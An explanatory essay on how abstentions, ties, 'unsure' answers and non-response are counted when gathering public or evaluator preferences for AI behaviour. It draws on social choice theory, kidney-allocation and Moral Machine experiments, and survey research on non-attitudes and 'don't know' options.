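# How to count abstention, indifference and non-response when eliciting preferences for AI values

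## What counts as silence, and why does the counting rule matter?

Preference elicitation for AI values is the practice of asking people how an AI system should behave and combining their answers into training data or written rules. Companies, research groups and public bodies all do this, and the people who answer may be paid evaluators, users or a sample of the public. They are nearly always far fewer than the people the system affects, and they also leave gaps by skipping questions, choosing "unsure" or replying that two options are equally good. Whoever combines the answers has to decide how to count these gaps. That decision can determine the outcome, but it is often visible only in the choice of denominator.

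A person affected by the system's behaviour is usually called a stakeholder. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for everyone affected, which will often include the public at large. The wide sense matters here because a narrower one, such as customers or survey participants, would leave most of the silence uncounted.

### Two routes from people to a model

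Developers more commonly elicit preferences through comparisons. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model produces two or more responses to a prompt, and a person picks the one that best meets some criterion, such as being helpful. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many of these choices so that it gives high scores to responses people would probably pick. Then they train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

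Evaluators disagree, but the reward model gives each response a single score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that fitting the model therefore works as a hidden voting rule. Under idealised conditions, it ranks responses by their Borda scores, meaning the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the response to a randomly drawn rival. The comparisons come from a small subset of evaluators, and the standard record includes only a preferred response and a rejected one. A tie, the judgment that neither response is better, therefore needs a special convention, and a footnote in the paper counts it as half a win for each response.

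The other route starts from written principles. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model revises its own answers using principles sampled from the list, and a model also judges, in place of the evaluator, which of two answers fits the principles better. The public need not be involved. Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, and Microsoft published a code of conduct for its models that September. According to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, an outside reviewer of Anthropic's document, noted that the company does not present it as a constitution in the law-school sense, one that flows from the governed.

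The public can vote on principles, usually through Polis, an open-source platform that presents short statements one at a time, records a vote on each and lets participants add statements for others to vote on. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 American adults used a version of Polis to choose principles for a chatbot. They could respond to each statement with "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure".

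The two routes also mix. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate responses to each of several prompts and explained their rankings. OpenAI then used this material to propose changes to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and adopted some of those changes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists this kind of exercise among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

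### One decision from many answers

Each route has to turn many people's answers into one decision, which is the basic task of social choice theory. The simplest case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* is a choice between two options. A vote for the first option counts as 1, a vote for the second as −1 and, optionally, an abstention as 0. Majority rule adds up these numbers. A positive sum selects the first option, a negative sum selects the second, and a sum of zero is a tie.

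Counting silence as zero already settles what it is worth, because adding zero leaves the sum unchanged. The encyclopedia entry then sets abstention aside for simplicity, so its version of Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, the classic procedural argument for majority rule, covers only groups in which everyone picks a side. For such groups, majority rule is the only rule that works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when people change their votes. A rule in this sense is also defined for a fixed set of people, so majority rule among two people and majority rule among three are different mathematical objects. Somebody therefore has to specify who is in the set before there is a rule to apply.

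Even if everyone answered in full, choosing a counting rule would still require judgment. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters all rank three options, A, B and C. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, puts C on top. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which uses head-to-head majorities and drops the weakest one when they form a cycle, elects B. Because the winner can depend on the rule, Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* treats the choice of rule as a value judgment in itself.

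In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) separates three choices that designers must make before they start: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). He argues that designers cannot leave these choices to the AI, since any procedure for settling them presupposes an answer. Silence can enter at standing, when someone draws up the list of people to ask, or at measurement, when those people receive the questions. By aggregation, it has usually become an empty cell in a table, and the reason for it may no longer be recorded.

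### The kinds of silence

Some people are silent because nobody asked them. OpenAI required its participants to read English and acknowledges that this and other criteria introduced selection bias. Huang and colleagues screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, after a pilot without the screen had data problems. The people excluded by these screens did not decline to answer, and they don't appear in the votes even as blanks, so inspecting the votes would not reveal them.

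Others receive an invitation and never respond. Survey researchers call this unit non-response, while a participant who skips a particular question is a case of item non-response. A person who was too busy leaves the same empty row as a person who wanted nothing to do with the survey. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Requirements for Calculating and Reporting Response Rates* therefore recommends that staff record, where possible, why each person did not respond, with a separate code for refusal.

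The line between answering and non-response is partly a convention. Training slides from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, AAPOR (2024), give several possible definitions of a complete interview, including answers to more than 80% of all the questions and answers to more than 80% of the questions the interviewer actually asked. An interview with between 50% and 80% answered is partial. Suppose a questionnaire has 50 questions, and a respondent is asked 40 of them and answers 34. She has answered 68% of all the questions and 85% of those she was asked, so her interview is partial under the first definition and complete under the second.

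On Polis that difference becomes very large, because most participants never see most of the statements. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. The median number of statements was 128, the median number of votes per participant was 32.5, and participants had access to less than half of a conversation's statements. Votes on unseen statements are missing because the software chooses which statement to show next. Gelauff points out that if the first few people pass on a statement, its priority can fall so far that hardly anyone else sees it. The data may not distinguish people who never saw a statement from people who saw it and did not vote. In the charts of Huang and colleagues, white stands for both.

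A pass is different because the participant saw the statement and pressed a button, though it is less clear what they meant by it. People may press "Pass / Unsure" because they need more time to decide, find the wording confusing or just want to see the next statement. Other people have no view but press "Agree" to move on. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude, and it looks the same in the tally as real agreement.

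Some people think about the options and still do not pick one. Suppose an evaluator has to choose between a blunt and a gentle chatbot reply to a patient asking about a bad diagnosis. She may judge the two equally good, which is indifference. Or she may find each better in a different respect, with no common scale for ranking them or calling them equal, which philosophers call incomparability. Most forms have a single option for both judgments, if they have one at all, and whether indecision usually amounts to indifference is an empirical question.

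Abstention, a deliberate choice not to take a side, can also be a protest. For Bachmann and colleagues, the first collective decision about any AI system comes before its design and is whether anyone should build it for that use at all. Someone who thinks the answer is no, and is then asked to compare two of the system's responses, has no way to express that opinion. She may have the strongest view of anyone asked. Counting her as neutral misrepresents her view, and so does assuming that she would have voted like the people who answered.

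Finally, some stakeholders cannot answer at all, so follow-up letters and better questionnaires, which can reduce other kinds of silence, do not help. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and that no one can survey, observe or scan people who do not exist yet. He worries more about future generations, whose interests people alive today tend to discount, than about children, as long as their parents have a say. For those who cannot speak, he thinks there may be no alternative to measurement by proxy, in which an available person tries to describe the views of an unavailable one. Conitzer and colleagues likewise suggest that small children and non-human animals might need dedicated representatives.

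### One vote, four results

A small example shows how much the result depends on the counting rule. A proposed principle for an AI system affects 1,000 people, and it passes if support exceeds half. 600 people never answer. Of the 400 who do, 180 agree, 120 disagree, 60 are unsure and 40 say either outcome is fine with them.

| Whose answers form the total | Calculation | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
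| Only people who agree or disagree | 180 of 300 | 60% | Passes |
| Everyone who answered, with the unsure and the indifferent as half a vote each | 230 of 400 | 57.5% | Passes |
| Everyone who answered, with only agreement as support | 180 of 400 | 45% | Fails |
| Everyone affected, with only agreement as support | 180 of 1,000 | 18% | Fails |

All four lines describe the same 1,000 people. Each figure is a correct answer to some question, and someone writing a press release could call any of them "support" without saying anything false.

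The two passing rules agree because counting each undecided person as half a vote moves the result toward 50% but never past it. With a threshold of exactly half, the outcome therefore depends only on whether more people agree than disagree. If the threshold were 58%, the principle would pass under one rule, at 60%, and fail under the half-vote rule, at 57.5%.

Under the two failing rules, a person who says that either outcome is fine counts as much against the principle as a person who opposes it. This favours the status quo, the option that stays in force if no change wins. If the principle were already in force and the vote were on dropping it, the 120 opponents would be the supporters of change. They would make up 30% of those who answered and 12% of those affected, so the principle would survive. The same opinions can therefore keep the principle out or in, depending on whether it was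 already in force. In May's terms, such a rule does not treat both options alike. That can be defensible, but it needs an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the presumption of innocence in a jury trial as a case where it is defensible.

The 18% figure is the easiest to misread. It is the share of stakeholders known to agree, which is a poor guide to how many actually do. If the 100 undecided people stay undecided, the principle needs support from 321 of the 600 absent people (53.5%) to have a majority of all 1,000. Among the people who answered and took a side, 60% favoured it, but the count doesn't show whether the absent people resemble them.

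Researchers who reuse old Polis votes also have to choose a counting rule, and their choices differ. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026), a study of how information moves between language-model agents, converts the votes of 12-person groups into text. Agreement keeps the statement, disagreement becomes an explicit objection, and a pass or a missing vote adds nothing. But the study selects its high-agreement cases by requiring at least ten of the twelve to agree, so a pass counts the same as an objection there. For the low-agreement cases, it measures the size of the minority among agree and disagree votes only. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) counts only support as approval, which puts opponents, neutral voters and people who never reacted to the statement into one group. In the example, this gives 180 approvals and 820 non-approvals.

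There are five main ways to treat a silence. Whoever counts the answers can leave it out, which gives the 60%, or count it as neutral, which gives the 57.5%. They can estimate what the missing people would have said from similar people's answers. They can reserve weight for the absent, so that a small turnout can change less than a large one. Or they can let a parent, a delegate or, more recently, a language model answer on the missing person's behalf.

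## Does declining to choose mean finding the options equal?

Giving half a vote to each side for someone who declines to choose makes sense if she thinks the two sides are equally good. It makes less sense if she cannot rank them, leans one way but would rather not act on it, or objects to the choice itself. Researchers who model preferences have often assumed that people who decline to choose find the options equal, partly because this keeps the mathematics simple. Experiments about choices involving organ transplants and self-driving cars suggest that this assumption is often wrong.

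### The small-improvement test

The evaluator in the earlier example cannot choose between the blunt and the gentle chatbot reply. Suppose somebody fixes a clumsy sentence in the blunt reply, and she agrees that this makes it slightly better. If she had judged the two original replies exactly equal, she should now prefer the improved reply to the gentle one. If she still cannot choose, she had not judged the originals equal.

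Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies it to Sartre's story of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. A slightly better chance of being useful in the war would not settle the matter for him. Standard decision theory excludes such incomparable options with the completeness axiom, under which, for any two options, either one is better or they are equal.

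The test rules out equality, but it doesn't prove incomparability. Suppose the evaluator's scores are 10 for the blunt reply, 13 for the improved blunt reply and 11.5 for the gentle one, and she notices only differences larger than 2. She will prefer the improved reply to the original but be unable to choose between the gentle reply and either of them, even though a single scale ranks all three. Some philosophers think that in every hard choice one option is better or they are equal, and the person just doesn't know which. Wang describes this as a minority view and rejects it, arguing that the student would still be torn if he knew exactly what each path would bring.

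Either way, recording her answers as equalities leads to a contradiction. If the gentle reply is equal to both the blunt reply and its improved version, then those two must be equal to each other, which she denies.

### Coin flips over a kidney

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested whether people who decline to choose behave as if the options were equal. Their participants, Americans who do small paid tasks online, saw 15 pairs of hypothetical patients, described by age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. They said which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. One group of 62 people could also answer "flip a coin". A second group of 60 had to name a patient.

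The researchers then tried two simple ways of handling the coin flips, either dropping them or counting each flip as half a vote for each patient. If either method were right, it should reproduce the proportions in the group that had no coin.

| Group and treatment | Votes for the majority patient | Votes for the other patient | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin available, 275 coin flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 88.7% |
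| Coin available, 275 coin flips split in half | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% |
| No coin available | 751 | 149 | 83.4% |

Dropping the coin flips made the majority look too large, and splitting them made it look too small. The researchers rejected both treatments at p < 0.01.

Without the coin option, roughly 195 of the 275 coin flips (71%) would have become votes for the majority patient, assuming that the two groups were alike and that nobody who named a patient would have switched. Dropping the coin flips amounts to assuming that 89% would have gone to that patient, and splitting them evenly amounts to assuming 50%. So many of the people who chose the coin apparently had a leaning, though a weaker one than the people who named a patient.

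That leaning varied in size by question. On the tenth, 35 of the 62 people chose the coin, 22 chose the majority patient and 5 chose the other. The group without a coin voted 54 to 6, which suggests that nearly all the coin-flippers leaned toward the majority patient. On the fourth question, the majority share without a coin was 70%, slightly below either treatment (75% and 72%). With about 60 people in each group, that gap may be due to chance, but the tenth question alone makes it doubtful that one fixed correction would work for every question.

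Letting people decline to choose can change which option wins. In an invented example from McElfresh and colleagues, X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone must choose, but when people can decline, 7 do so and Y leads by 5 to 4. In their actual data, the same patient had the majority in both groups on all 15 questions, so the option to decline changed the margins but never the winner. Margins still matter when a proposal needs a supermajority, or when developers train a model to match the proportions. The statistical evidence is also somewhat weaker than it looks, because the test treats all the votes as independent although each person cast 15.

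### Why people choose the coin

The same researchers modelled several explanations of indecision mathematically. Each model assigns a patient a utility, a number for how strongly the person favours giving that patient the kidney, and sets a threshold λ (lambda).

| Cause of indecision | When the person chooses the coin |
|---|---|
| Small difference | The two utilities differ by less than λ |
| Large difference | The two utilities differ by more than λ |
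| Both options bad | Both utilities are below λ |
| Both options good | Both utilities are above λ |
| Conflict between attributes | Neither patient is better than the other on every attribute by at least λ |

Only the small-difference model comes close to the usual assumption that people who decline to choose find the options equal. The large-difference model has no obvious rationale, and the researchers included it for completeness. In practice, all five models allow for noise. Each possible answer has a score, and the probability of giving that answer is proportional to e raised to the score, so a person near the threshold sometimes chooses the coin and sometimes a patient.

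In the second study, 132 people judged 40 random pairs each, with the coin available. The researchers set aside 26 who never used it. For each of the other 106, they fitted the models to half of the person's answers and tested them on the rest. The small-difference model did best for 29 people, the both-good model for 22, the large-difference model for 11 and the both-bad model for 8. A small neural network, which doesn't explain why people were undecided, did best for 30. Two simpler baselines did best for the remaining 6, and the conflict model did best for nobody.

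Near-equality was therefore the best explanation for about a quarter of the participants. But 20 answers is little data, and the leading models were hard to tell apart. For a typical participant, the small-difference model assigned a probability of about 43% to the answer the person chose and the both-good model assigned 44%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers. The study is stronger evidence that people's reasons differ than of what any one person's reason is.

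The failure of the conflict model is only limited evidence against incomparability, because the model is crude. It scores a patient only by the attribute on which that patient compares worst, regardless of how much better the patient does on the others. Someone could feel a serious conflict between age and dependants without following that rule.

People may also want the coin for its own sake. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when they could. They could evidently rank the patients, but may not have thought one drink should decide who gets a kidney. Someone who reasons this way sees the coin as a third option, a fair lottery, which she prefers to choosing either patient. The researchers also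 consider a less principled motive, which is to avoid a difficult decision and perhaps the responsibility for it.

### "Treat them equally"

A dispute about self-driving cars raises the same problem on a larger scale. The Moral Machine was a website where millions of people decided whom a car should spare when it could not save everyone. Its creators reported that participants preferred, among other things, to spare the young over the old and high-status people over low-status people. Every scenario required a choice between two groups.

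Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this format had produced some of the preferences. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simplified questions, one for each characteristic. About half had to choose which group the car should save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also say that the car should treat the two groups equally. On the question about men and women, 87.7% of those who had to choose a group saved women, while 97.9% of those offered equal treatment chose it.

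The equality option did not mention killing, which may have made it more popular. In a second study, with 843 Americans, it was therefore reworded to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but for lawfulness, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considered only things like the number of lives at stake to one that also considered who the people were.

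In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine's creators, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), accepted that the method affects the answers but argued that this is also true of the new method. They said the first study's equality option could just as accurately have stated that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also compared the first two studies and found that the new wording lowered the share of equality answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

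Their other evidence came from an unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After 13 scenarios, users could set a slider for each characteristic, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, social status, whether to spare pedestrians over passengers, and whether the car should avoid intervening. It was not the most common position for age, the number of lives, obeying the law, or humans over pets. The slider results clearly contradicted the scenario results only for social status, where users had favoured high-status people in the scenarios.

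The two sides mostly agree, then, that people want equal treatment on gender once they can ask for it, but they disagree about age. About 80% chose equality on age in Bigman and Gray's first study, while the slider users leaned toward saving the young. Both results have weaknesses. The survey's wording made equality attractive, and each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have kept people near those choices. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern in the sliders that people had moved, but a person who moves a slider a little may still be anchored to its starting point.

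Someone who chooses "treat them equally" is not abstaining, even though the option favours neither group, because they oppose both of the other options rather than leaving the decision to others. In the gender question, 97.9% chose equal treatment. Dropping their answers as abstentions would let the remaining 2.1% decide, and so would counting each answer as half a vote for each side. Unless the 2.1% split evenly, the car would favour one sex against the wishes of nearly everyone.

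Awad and colleagues offer a partial defence of forced choices. Their scenarios varied at least two characteristics at once, so a user who thought age irrelevant could ignore it and choose based on another characteristic. If millions had done so, the results would have shown no effect of age. This defence works for someone who wants the car to disregard a characteristic and has another reason for choosing, but it works less well for someone whose idea of fairness concerns the overall pattern of decisions.

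*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows why with a small allocation problem, adapted here to scholarships. Two scholarships must each go to either Ana or Ben. The respondent strongly wants them to get one each, but she also slightly favors Ana, who is her niece. When she is asked who should get the first scholarship, the fair answer depends on who gets the second: Ana if Ben gets it, and Ben if Ana does. These two cases cancel out, so her slight preference for family decides, and she answers Ana. The same happens when she is asked about the second scholarship. An algorithm that learns from her answers will give Ana both, which is close to the worst result by the respondent's own standards.

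Flanigan and Si prove that if a priority cancels out in this way, no method can recover its weight from single-case comparisons, however many there are. The respondent might sensibly decline both questions and still have a firm view about how the rule should work.

### When people have to choose anyway

Most preference data come from people who could neither leave the choice to a coin flip nor mark the options as equal. If some of them were undecided, their answers may show signs of it.

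In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), 20 Americans talked through three kidney comparisons each, and some said they were unsure of their judgments. Flanigan and Si later searched the transcripts for signs of indecision and found at least one in 18 of the 20. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." This figure probably overstates how common indecision is on ordinary questions, because the signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in any speech. The interviewers had also picked two of the three comparisons because people in an earlier study often changed their answers to them.

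Changes in people's answers to repeated questions are further evidence. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions of kidney choices over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their more frequent answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone choosing at random would do so about a third of the time over six showings, so most people seem to have had some leaning. They were less consistent when more attributes favoured each patient, when they considered more attributes, and when they took longer to answer. The researchers conclude that the changes were not just random noise.

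Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that incomparability could produce this pattern without the person making any mistake. Suppose the evaluator finds the blunt reply 3 points better for honesty and 2 points worse for kindness. If honesty has weight w and kindness has weight 1 − w, the blunt reply wins when 3w − 2(1 − w) > 0, or w > 0.4. She has no exact weight in mind, so she uses a slightly different one each time she has to choose. If her weights hover around 0.4, she will sometimes reverse her answer. If the blunt reply were better on both counts, changing the weights could not reverse it.

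An algorithm that assumes a single fixed ranking will treat her reversals as errors. In Benavoli and colleagues' mathematical model, an AI assistant that does this and is certain of its estimate of what she wants never defers to her. They call current alignment practice "flawed from the start" because it generally gives people no way to say that two options are incomparable. The kidney data fit their account, but they also fit a simpler one, that people waver just because the patients' totals are close, as they often are when several attributes favour each patient.

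A person who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily between incomparable cities, or may have formed a preference while thinking about it. Wang doubts that choice data can ever separate these explanations, because the record is the same in all three cases. Wang thinks adding an "incomparable" button would not be enough, because respondents would need conceptual training to distinguish incomparability from indifference and from uncertainty. Leaving the task to trained experts would make the answers less representative.

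Flanigan and Si separate indifference, where a person has little reason to favour either option, from conflict, where she has strong reasons on both sides that nearly balance. For some purposes this distinction may not be needed. In their simulations, an algorithm estimated how much weight artificial respondents gave to five priorities. At a moderate level of indecision, after 100 comparisons, its error was 0.34 if it discarded undecided answers and 0.014 if it used them, out of a maximum of 2. The error was 0.16 when respondents always picked a side, with exactly the kind of noise the algorithm assumed. An undecided answer is informative because it limits the weights the person could have. Including whether the cause was conflict or indifference in the algorithm's data made almost no difference.

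These artificial respondents reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Real people might report indecision to save effort, which would make the gain smaller. Even when we know a person's weights, we still have to decide how to use them. Someone who is indifferent can accept either outcome, which leaves room for compromise, while someone who is conflicted finds the decision morally difficult.

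In the same simulations, when undecided people had to pick a side and did so at random, the learned rule lost only 0.5% of the achievable benefit on average, but 21% in the worst case. When they favoured the candidate most like themselves, it lost 2.6% on average and 39% in the worst case. An average accuracy score could therefore look reassuring even if the rule did badly in particular cases.

### Indecision in language models

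In some training methods, such as constitutional AI, language models judge responses in place of people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked several models released in 2024 and 2025 to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. The models rarely chose to flip a coin, though people often did. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

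The researchers then fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by participants in the second study of McElfresh and colleagues. The models began to choose the coin, but in more than 60% of the cases where they did, the human had picked a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the human had chosen the coin. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because people differ and the prompts described only the patients, not the person whose answer the model had to predict.

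In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), six models faced Moral Machine dilemmas and could escalate the decision instead of making it, which they did in 68% to 100% of cases. Unlike a coin flip, which settles the matter, escalation hands the decision to someone else. The paper interprets the high rates as appropriate uncertainty about dilemmas with no correct answer. But if a model escalates every dilemma, its escalations don't show which ones are hard.

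When language models do choose, their answers can form cycles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that random noise around a single ranking could not explain the inconsistencies they observed. A mixture of several rankings, each internally consistent, predicted the choices better. This resembles the evaluator whose weights shift between honesty and kindness, and developers face a similar risk that a single averaged score will merge rankings that different users would want to keep apart.

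## Should people be given a way not to answer?

An evaluator who has to pick one of two responses will pick one even if she has no view, and the record will look the same as if she had one. A "don't know" button lets her decline to choose, but it also lets people decline when they do have a view and lack the confidence or patience to state it. Survey researchers have argued for decades about which problem is worse, and the evidence suggests that it depends on how much people know about the question and on who uses the button.

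### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964. On several political issues, people's answers hardly predicted their answers to the same question months later, which suggested that many of them had no opinion to report. They may have answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the ratings used to train AI have the same problem. A rater may prefer one of two responses or have no preference, but the form records only a choice between them, so a single answer cannot show that she has no preference. Asking the same question again can help, because someone with a preference should usually give the same answer, while someone who guesses will change hers about half the time.

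The researchers looked for such changes in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave to very similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

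Some of these people may have had good reason to change their rating. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had both the same prompt and the same reply, and in 44 of those the reply also came from the same model. Those 44 pairs are the best evidence of inconsistent rating. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 25 involved small talk or factual questions. Another 18 cases involved matters of opinion, contested values or tasks such as writing a story, and they classified none of these as non-attitudes. They thought most people in these cases had constructed a preference on the spot from whatever came to mind. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral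 answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The PRISM data are therefore much clearer evidence of non-attitudes about greetings than about values.

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers compared prompts they judged equivalent. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three such pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. But the average ratings of the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so many raters may have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

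### Whose ratings a filter removes

One remedy is to remove people who seem inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing this in PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by about 13 points. These figures can't be interpreted without knowing how they measured inconsistency, because here they did not use repeated or reworded prompts.

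They sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each person and theme, they calculated a ratio:

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of her ratings of the same size

A low ratio means she rated prompts on the same theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means her ratings varied as much within the theme as in general.

People may rate prompts differently because they see differences between them, without having changed their minds. Suppose two people rate five prompts about privacy. The first gives every prompt 80. The second decides that two of them are innocent questions and gives 20, 20, 80, 80 and 80. The first person's ratio is 0 and the second's is higher, although the second may have read the prompts more carefully. The second person's average is 56, compared with 80 for the first. People who make distinctions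 can therefore look both inconsistent and lenient, even if they have firm views.

The ratio and the average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65. The more consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half, which is where the 13-point figure comes from. If both halves rated equally many prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

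The flipped verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with drawing from all raters, the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when the raters came only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how these counts produce 18.6%. The counts do show that the choice of raters can change the label when only a few people judge each prompt, as is common in RLHF.

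The filter would mostly remove lenient raters, whatever their background. Race, gender, age, education, income and politics explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, although an analysis of 97 raters could have missed small effects. A model trained on the remaining ratings would probably refuse more requests, and the researchers leave open whether it would be a better model.

They also estimated that about half of the variation their model left unexplained was between themes, and only about a tenth was between people. Rewriting the questions on the worst themes might therefore do more than dropping raters.

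Repeating some questions would be a more direct check. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of the items twice, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Researchers couldn't tell from the repeats whether a rater has no view or constructs a new one each time, but they wouldn't penalise a rater for treating different prompts differently.

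### What a "don't know" option changes

Designers can also let people without a view leave the question unanswered. Most survey organisations do not offer this option, largely because of a 2002 paper by Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. The researchers were concerned about satisficing, which means giving an answer just good enough to avoid the work of thinking. They found that the least educated respondents were the most likely to choose the no-opinion option. Offering it also reduced the number of usable answers without improving the quality of those that remained.

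These interviews took place around 1990, in person or by telephone. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) ran a new experiment online, where much of the data for AI is now collected. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies and gave a random half of them a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip questions.

People who weren't offered a "don't know" option skipped 10 questions out of 19,240. People who were offered one said "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times out of 19,240, or 15%. Letting people skip questions is therefore a poor substitute for a visible "don't know", at least on this kind of paid panel. The rate varied with the difficulty of the subject. On the estate tax, 38.5% said "don't know", and on capital gains tax 20% did, compared with about 6% to 13% on the other issues. One participant who said "don't know" about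 the estate tax and then had to answer anyway wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

How much a "don't know" option changes the results depends on whether support is measured among everyone asked or only among people who took a side. Among everyone asked, average support for the policies fell from 67.3% to 58.8% when the option was offered, and three policy positions lost their majority. Among people who took a side, the balance moved by only about one percentage point on average, which could be chance. This small shift supports Krosnick and colleagues, since it suggests that the people who chose "don't know" would otherwise have split much like those who took a side.

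The changes were larger than average among people who knew little about politics. Elkjær and Wlezien measured political knowledge with five factual questions, and 18% of participants got at most one right. About half of this group wanted to keep the estate tax when they had to choose, compared with 39% of those who took a side when "don't know" was available. Offering "don't know" raised the group's measured support by 5.6 points on infrastructure spending and 7.2 points on abortion. The best-informed people's answers to these three questions hardly changed. On three other issues, though, the least-informed group did not move in the direction the researchers had predicted.

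Their explanation is that people without a view guess, which pulls the result toward 50%. If a share g of the group guesses at random and the rest favour the policy at rate p, the survey will show:

measured support = g/2 + (1 − g)p

For the estate tax, p is 0.39 and measured support without the option is about 0.49, which gives g ≈ 0.91. Guessing alone would explain the change only if about nine in ten of the least-informed people were guessing, which seems too many even for a question on which 38.5% of all participants said "don't know". The group was small, so chance may account for part of the difference. People who leaned toward keeping the tax may also have been more likely to use the option, in which case it removed real opinions along with guesses.

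### Who says "don't know"

The political scientist Adam Berinsky found signs of such hidden opinions in American survey data from 1992. He concluded that polls overstated support for government efforts to integrate schools, because some opponents said "don't know" rather than admit to a socially unacceptable view. His statistical method models both whether people answer and what they would say, and allows hidden factors to influence both. The method depends on assumptions about opinions that nobody observed, so Berinsky also tested it against actual votes. It predicted the result of the 1989 New York mayoral race more accurately than the unadjusted polls did.

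On welfare, the missing opinions probably lean the other way. In a 2002 article, *Silent Voices*, Berinsky argued that economically disadvantaged people, who are natural supporters of the welfare state, find it harder than better-off people to form coherent and consistent opinions about welfare policy. He attributed this to both unequal resources and the political culture around the issue. In his 2004 book of the same name, he called the resulting distortion of polls "exclusion bias". No single correction will work for both cases, because a pollster who assumed that every "don't know" hid a disadvantaged person's support for redistribution would misread the people who were hiding their opposition to integrated schools.

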